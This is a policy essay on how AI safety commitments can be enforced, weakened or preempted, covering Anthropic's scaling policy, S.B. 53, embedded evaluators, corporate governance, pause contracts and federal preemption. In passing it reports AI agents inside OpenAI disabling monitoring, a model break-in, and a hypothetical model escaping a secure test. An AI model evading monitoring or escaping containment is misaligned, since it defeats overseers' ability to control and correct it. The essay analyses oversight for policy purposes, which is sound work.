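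State attorneys general could ask to receive assessors' referrals and could sue over breaches of the audit rules, but they could not issue emergency orders. If the US attorney general then sued over the same breaches, the state suits would have to wait, even if the federal government pursued its case half-heartedly.

Congress could make an assessor's referral automatically suspend the model for 14 days unless the Secretary lifted the suspension with written reasons. Developers would probably challenge this under the private nondelegation doctrine. Requiring an official to confirm each suspension within a day or two would make the law easier to defend, but a Secretary who did not want to act could then let the suspension lapse.

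## Do companies' promises and contracts hold them?

A developer needs no help from Congress or a regulator to promise that it will stop a dangerous model, but whether anyone can enforce that promise depends largely on its form.

| Form | Example | Who can enforce it | What they could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A consumer protection agency or state attorney general, if the policy misled people | A penalty, or an order to stop misleading people |
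| Promise to a government | The White House accord of September 2026 | Nobody in court | Nothing, though officials may retaliate |
| Rule in a company's constitution | The power of Anthropic's trust to elect directors | Directors, trustees or large shareholders, and for a charity the attorney general | An order that blocks or reverses a decision |
| Contract term | Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI | The parties, and sometimes outsiders they meant to benefit | Money for their loss, or sometimes an order to perform |

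A company can rewrite its own policy at any time without violating consumer protection law, as long as it doesn't mislead people. In a suit filed in November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. The Associated Press reports that he cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. To win on this point, he has to show that OpenAI's public statements misrepresented what it was doing.

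Companies have found it easy to neglect their promises to governments. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) gives the example of Google, which had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limits but released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual document describing them. Google published one weeks later, and no government could have sued it for the delay. In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic welcomed the safety plans of more than 16 companies but said governments needed to enforce their transparency.

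Officials can sometimes retaliate instead of suing. If Anthropic broke the pledges it gave Commerce Secretary Lutnick in June 2026, his department could try to reimpose export controls on Anthropic's models. But this threat depends on the same discretion that made the June order hard to predict.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause ended

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help with something dangerous, such as making biological weapons, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place. The company described the safeguards for the next level of danger in detail but left those for higher levels mostly undefined. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily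 pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, which many readers took as a promise to stop.

The promise was always weaker than it sounded. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, an online discussion of an earlier version of the policy, one critic argued that it did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic probably wouldn't wait for sufficient safeguards. Ayobami points out that by version 2.1, in March 2025, Anthropic had also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a similar capability without them.

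Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that newer models are available before they finish.

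Anthropic also said that the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that no company could meet some of the higher requirements on its own. A RAND report described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Anthropic says the old policy worked for a time. By its account, the policy led it to build filters against chemical and biological misuse and to activate stricter safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its introduction. The company is judging its own record, but the filters exist. An unenforceable promise seems to have influenced Anthropic while the safeguards were within its means.

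Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone is that it could make the world less safe. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, Anthropic argues that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and that a developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four developers adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the total falls from 4 points to 3. If the other three each become riskier by 0.4 points because they lose the benefit of its research and example, the total rises to 4.2. In this example, the pause raises the total only if each of them becomes riskier by more than a third of a point. Nobody knows the real figure, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge because it earns money by continuing.

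Other critics were angrier about the lost trust than about the reasoning. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the change, one participant wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and ordered them not to untie him. Anthropic's board, however, could release the company with a vote. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI developers worthless.

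In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change openly, and says it had not yet faced a situation in which pausing would have let less careful rivals move ahead. But the theory of time inconsistency would predict such a change, because a promise to pause requires little sacrifice while the danger is distant and much more as it approaches.

Anthropic still makes narrower promises. It will delay a "highly capable" model until it has a strong argument that the model is safe, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model too. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures, delaying its own model if necessary. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing. Several developers now have models of similar ability, so Anthropic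 will rarely have clear evidence of a lead.

Anthropic also decides for itself when a model is highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. The company revised this test in April and July. It has now clarified that a steady pace of progress would not meet the test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Since 2023 it has published eight revisions of the policy, five of them in 2026.

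### California's penalty for breaking a published plan

California's S.B. 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to follow the safety frameworks they publish. According to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025), the attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework, makes a false statement or fails to report an incident. Nobody else can bring such a case, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

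A penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a frontier developer. Suppose that ignoring its framework lets a developer release a model a month early, which is worth $100 million. If the attorney general has a 50 per cent chance of suing and winning, and the court counts ten violations, the expected penalty is $5 million. The court would have to count 200 violations for the expected penalty to match the gain. Bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits, such as Bonta's public nuisance suit against OpenAI, probably deter developers more.

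The statute also gives developers a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also act independently for long periods. In a lawsuit, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge to read the framework differently from the company that wrote it.

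S.B. 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so the attorney general probably could not use S.B. 53 to enforce promises that appear only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### The promises of September 2026

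On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they publish.

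Evaluators used to run most of their tests on finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss how a company uses its models internally and how well it monitors them. Apollo's business is testing AI models, so it would gain work from wider access, but its argument about timing is sound.

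Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-level access to METR, the non-profit that had helped investigate the break-in. A Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what was removed. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

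Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, has had a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that firms should not assess a developer with which they have other significant business.

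On 5 November, METR published its first report under the new arrangement, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model depends on the same question. According to the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep competitors from benefiting from confidential information. Readers therefore still have to take much of the evidence on trust, but they can now rely on METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's.

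OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, the day California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators with separate tasks:

- Apollo will send six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results.
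- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI gives evaluators narrower access than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complains that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to have permission to talk to staff. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects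 to deepen its relationships with them.

Under further terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that refusal. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls clearly short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI instead links the programme to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Mowshowitz accepts that it may meet that weaker promise.

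An evaluator could sue a company that withdrew the agreed access, but would struggle to prove much financial loss. Its best remedy is to tell the public. Apollo therefore considers its right to explain the limits of its work essential to the deal. Publicity can embarrass OpenAI, but neither company's arrangement lets an evaluator stop a model.

### A trust and a foundation with power over directors

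A company's charter is usually harder to change than its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Only shareholders, not the public, can sue over how directors strike that balance, and those suing generally need to own at least 2 per cent of the shares between them.

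Anthropic added a second safeguard in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors. Directors chosen by the trust have been a majority of the board since April 2026. The trustees could therefore choose directors willing to accept a long and expensive pause, though they cannot order one.

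Under Anthropic's policy, the trust also approves the choice of outside reviewers and can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports. If a report relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve it. But the board can change the policy without the trust's approval, as long as it consults the trust first. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company and some large shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but the public cannot, and the trust has no individual beneficiaries who could sue.

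OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. AGI means roughly an AI system that can do most valuable work better than people. The charter is only a published policy, so no rival could sue OpenAI for continuing to compete.

OpenAI accepted firmer duties in October 2025, when it reorganised its business. It began as a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the plan, and they used this power to negotiate. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, along with a stake of about 26 per cent. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can halt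 a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it.

The two attorneys general can monitor these terms and could probably go to court if OpenAI broke them. No public official has agreed to similar terms with Anthropic's trust. But without the attorneys general, OpenAI's arrangement works only if the foundation is willing to confront the company. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board in 2025, and the terms required only two foundation directors to be off that board within a year.

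### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

OpenAI also put a safeguard in its contract with Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019. Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. The clause was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the charity's control.

It also meant that Microsoft could lose access just as OpenAI's technology became most valuable, and that OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI whenever the two companies negotiated. The companies rewrote the terms over the following years.

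- In 2023, according to later press reports, they agreed on a financial test of AGI, based on whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits.
- In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would last until 2032 and include models made after AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel had verified AGI.
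- In April 2026 they agreed that those payments would continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, up to a total cap.

Under the new terms, reaching AGI would no longer cut off Microsoft's access to the models or end OpenAI's payments. The companies changed the terms by agreement, as any two parties may, so neither broke the contract. The public, which the clause was supposed to protect, had no right to object.

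### A contract to pause

No frontier developers appear to have signed an enforceable contract to pause. Suppose that five of them wrote one with these invented terms:

1. The parties are the five developers and an independent charity.
2. The pause starts if an outside evaluator confirms that any party's model has escaped from a secure test and broken into another company's systems.
3. No party may then train a more powerful model for six months.
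4. Three arbitrators, two of them technical experts, settle any dispute within 14 days.
5. Each developer deposits money with a bank and loses it if the arbitrators find that it broke the pause.

The deposit has to outweigh the gain from cheating:

*S* × *p* > *G*

Here *S* is the deposit, *p* is the chance that the arbitrators catch a cheat, and *G* is what cheating is worth. If six months of secret training is worth $3 billion, the deposit must be more than $5 billion when the chance of getting caught is 60 per cent, and more than $10 billion when it is 30 per cent. Embedded evaluators would make secret training harder to hide, so the contract could require a much smaller deposit.

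The arbitrators' decision could be easier to enforce abroad than a court judgment. More than 170 countries, including the United States and China, have joined a 1958 convention under which their courts generally enforce foreign arbitration awards. But American courts will not usually enforce a sum meant to punish a breach rather than estimate the loss it causes. If a developer broke the agreement and took $3 billion of business from those that had paused, a $3 billion deposit would probably be valid. A $10 billion deposit would be hard to defend, because the danger to the public does not count as a loss to the other parties. A $3 billion deposit would deter cheating only if the arbitrators were almost certain to catch it.

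### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a joint pause looks like such an agreement. Companies that break the law risk criminal fines of up to $100 million, and their customers can sue for three times their losses. A court would also refuse to enforce an illegal contract, so a developer that wanted to escape the pause could argue that the contract was illegal.

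A good safety reason may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that it could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Officials also have reason to distrust safety agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research agreement on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting the accusation.

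The developers could argue that a short pause after a defined accident is more like a common technical standard, which courts judge by its effects. They might win, but few companies would risk billions on an untested argument. Congress could pass an exemption, or the president could use the Defense Production Act. The Justice Department could state in advance that it did not intend to sue, though this would not bind the states, private plaintiffs or a later administration. All of these options require government action before the developers could make the agreement, which was meant to work without it.

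A developer could avoid much of this risk by making the promise to a company it does not compete with. For example, a cloud company could reserve the right to cut off computing power after an escape, much as an insurer can attach conditions to its cover. But the cloud company earns money from that computing, so it has a reason to waive the condition. Developers could also publish separate promises to pause if the others did, as Anthropic has partly done. These promises are legally safer as long as each company decides independently, but nobody could enforce them.

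### Agreeing to let each other go

Even a lawful contract would bind the developers only as long as at least one of them wanted it to. Suppose the pause has begun and would cost each of the five developers $2 billion in delayed sales. A developer that cheated alone could expect to lose money, because of the deposit. But if all five sign a release, as contract law normally allows, each saves $2 billion and gets its deposit back.

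McCallum's objection also applies to companies. The contract removes each developer's temptation to cheat the others, but they may still be tempted to abandon it together. They would all feel this temptation at once, when the evaluator had just confirmed a dangerous escape and the costs of the pause were beginning.

The charity is a party to the sample contract so that the others cannot cancel it without the charity's signature. The charity would need its own source of money. Ending the pause would save the five developers $10 billion in total, so they could offer the charity a $1 billion donation in return for its signature and still gain. The charity's rules could forbid it to take money from any of the developers, and a state attorney general could go to court if the trustees broke those rules.

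## How could Congress or a president switch these measures off?

A government can release itself from its own laws, much as developers that sign a contract to pause can agree to release one another. Congress can repeal a law, but other methods are often easier. It can override state laws, protect companies from lawsuits or refuse to fund an agency. A president can dismiss the agency's head or decline to enforce the law.

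### Why one Congress cannot bind the next

If Congress passed an AI safety law in 2027 with a clause forbidding its repeal before 2040, the Congress elected in 2028 could repeal the clause and the law in a single bill, and courts would apply the later statute. Every Congress gets the same power from the Constitution, so an earlier Congress cannot limit a later one. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that one legislature "cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature".

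In 2010, Congress created a similar measure, a board whose cuts to Medicare spending would take effect automatically unless Congress replaced them. The law said Congress could abolish the board only by passing a special resolution in 2017, with three-fifths of each house in favor. No president ever appointed a member, and no such resolution passed. Congress still abolished the board in February 2018 through an ordinary budget law.

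Legal scholars disagree about whether legislatures should be able to entrench a law, meaning protect it from their successors. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defended the practice in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), arguing that many ordinary laws already limit what later legislatures can do. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport objected that a bare majority about to be voted out could then entrench a partisan law.

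Some states limit legislators' power to change laws that voters pass by ballot initiative. California's legislature needs voters' approval to amend such a law, unless the initiative allows amendment without it. State legislators would therefore find an AI safety initiative harder to weaken than S.B. 53, though Congress could still preempt it.

### What makes repeal costly

A repeal bill usually needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. An AI law passed in 2027 could therefore survive even if 59 senators came to oppose it.

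Congress could use two procedures that need only a simple majority in the Senate. One is budget reconciliation, which is for changing taxes and spending. In 2017 Congress used it to cut the penalty for not having health insurance to zero, while leaving the legal duty to have insurance in place. It could try the same with the fines in an AI law. The other is the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn a recent agency rule and stops the agency from issuing a similar one without new legislation. Congress overturned more than a dozen rules this way in 2017. It could use this procedure against a danger threshold that an agency had recently set, but not against one written into the statute.

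Elections can also affect whether a programme survives. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed federal domestic programmes from 1971 to 2003 and found that a programme was more likely to end as the balance of parties in Congress moved away from what it was when the programme began.

A law is more likely to last if repealing it would hurt people with influence. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik contrasts airline deregulation, which lasted because it remade the industry, with the 1986 tax reform. The tax reform abolished many special tax breaks but left the groups that wanted them as strong as before, and Congress later restored many of the breaks.

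Companies that opposed a law can also come to support it once they have spent money to comply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law makes a developer spend $200 million to build secure testing facilities and $20 million a year to run them. Once the facilities are built, repeal would save the developer only $20 million a year, and would let a new rival enter the market without spending the $200 million. The developer might well defend the law. A duty to delay every release by a month would not win supporters this way, because the yearly cost of complying stays the same.

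The government can also put a promise in a contract. In the 1980s, regulators promised favourable accounting rules to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones. Congress restricted those rules in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held that the government owed the banks damages. A similar contract could make it expensive for Congress to abandon a promise to share AI insurers' losses. This approach would be less effective at protecting a duty to halt dangerous models, because members of the public would have no contract to sue on.

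### How to disable a law without repealing it

An agency that depends on yearly appropriations can lose its funding if either house of Congress refuses to approve them. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, but later spending bills would still have to provide the money.

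Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money on a particular task. Federal law lets people with criminal convictions ask the firearms bureau to restore their right to own guns. In 1992 Congress barred the bureau from spending anything on individuals' requests, and ten years later the Supreme Court held that applicants could not go to court instead. A similar ban in a spending bill could stop an AI agency from licensing assessors.

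A president can act without Congress. Since June 2026, presidents have been able to dismiss the heads of most regulatory agencies at will. They can also tell officials not to enforce a law, as Trump did with TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok from American app stores on 19 January 2025 unless its owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law days before the ban took effect automatically. App stores faced fines of up to $5,000 per user, or about $850 billion for 170 million Americans. But on 20 January Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he kept extending the order until a deal for the American business closed a year later. Apple and Google restored the app within a month of his first order, after the attorney general assured them that they would not face penalties.

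Only the attorney general could enforce the TikTok ban, and courts rarely review a decision not to enforce a law. A self-executing trigger in an AI law would have the same weakness unless Congress also let states or private citizens sue.

### Shielding developers from lawsuits

Congress can block lawsuits in all fifty states with a single statute. In 2005 it protected gun makers and sellers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, and told courts to dismiss cases already under way. New York City lost a suit it had filed in 2000 as a result. A similar law for AI developers could end the pending suits against OpenAI, though Congress cannot reopen a court's final judgment. Like a safe harbour, it would also weaken insurance as a safety measure.

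Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced a narrower liability shield, the RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect a developer from lawsuits over an AI system's mistakes if a doctor, lawyer or other professional was using the system to serve a client. The developer would have to publish technical documents about the model, and would lose the protection if it had been reckless. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. It would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve a professional serving a client.

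Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the opposite that September. Their bill would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers for harm, according to Faegre Drinker's *California Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and More Developments* (2025). The bill has not become law either.

### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

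Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. House Republican leaders then tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, an attempt Kleinman criticises in *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president can't cancel a state law, so the order uses indirect pressure. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the order directed the attorney general to form a team of lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome would also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules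 implicitly override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law.

Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that, according to EPIC, removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the main reason, because the legislature had already delayed the original law after businesses complained. That law mostly concerned discrimination by automated systems rather than catastrophic risk.

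The White House helped stop Representative Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah with only a letter. Fiefia, a Republican, has since beaten a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. He plans to bring the bill back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

### Would ordinary lawsuits survive preemption?

The order and the three proposals in Congress would affect state laws and lawsuits differently.

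| Text | State laws it targets | Do ordinary lawsuits survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | AI laws that the administration considers onerous | Yes, because an order cannot change state injury law |
| Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years | Yes, because the draft expressly keeps common law remedies |
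| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, with no expiry date | Almost certainly, because it keeps generally applicable laws, though it does not name injury suits |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Probably, but the sponsor has published only a summary |

The draft Great American AI Act would leave ordinary injury claims alone because they fall under common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case, including negligence. But it might block the strict liability that Weil wants state legislatures to enact, because a new statute aimed at AI developers is not common law. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, expects courts to ask whether a state law regulates development in practice, whatever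 its wording. A developer could argue that strict liability or compulsory insurance does this. The FRONTIER Act would be less likely to block either, because neither is mainly about transparency, audits or incident reports.

Developers could still argue that the bill blocks some court rulings against them. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, bars any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that puts new obligations on developers in those three areas. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on extra state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked a patient's negligence claim. The bill's exception for generally applicable laws makes that result unlikely here, at least for damages. But if Bonta won a court order making OpenAI accept outside audits, the company could argue that the order was a forbidden state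 requirement. Congress could remove most of the doubt by copying the draft Act's exception for common law remedies and adding court orders to it.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill targets laws such as California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315. The ban on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a safety framework. The duty to retain a licensed assessor might never begin if the government licensed no assessors. Under the July text, the ban also does not depend on the federal duties, so if a court struck those duties down, states might still be unable to replace them.

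On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would set a minimum and let states go further. Lau and colleagues report that she may advance it without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. Courts might struggle to decide which state laws are "more protective". Suppose federal law required an audit every six months with a redacted public report, and a state required one audit a year with a full public report. The state law would require fewer audits but more disclosure.

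### One national rule or fifty sources of action

Supporters of preemption want companies to have one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the tech trade group CCIA, cites online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

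The cost argument is weaker for frontier safety laws. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, by CCIA's count, but very few concern catastrophic risk. Bullock describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical, and they mostly affect companies that can afford lawyers.

A better argument for a federal law is that states lack the staff to supervise frontier developers. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a minimal safety framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. Federal rules could set a minimum quality for these documents. He considers the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but still thinks its preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good.

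He worries most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as the risks grow and become harder to deny. Fiefia told a Washington panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, said she was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government was doing because "it just takes too long".

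Developers often apply one large state's rules everywhere, so California can partly make up for inaction by Congress. But Cato sees this as a problem, since a single state can in effect set a national standard. If California chose a bad test for dangerous models, developers in the rest of the country might have to follow it.

The obstacles that make it hard for Congress to pass an AI safety law also make it hard to preempt state laws. From January 2027, a preemption bill will have to pass a Democratic House. Each new state law also increases the number Congress would have to displace. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," said Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

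Congress could keep most of the benefit of a national rule by overriding a state law only while an equivalent federal duty was in force. If the government failed to license assessors, or a court struck down the federal audits, states could enforce their own audit laws again. Developers would have to be ready to comply with both federal and state rules, but they would have a reason to want the federal system to work.
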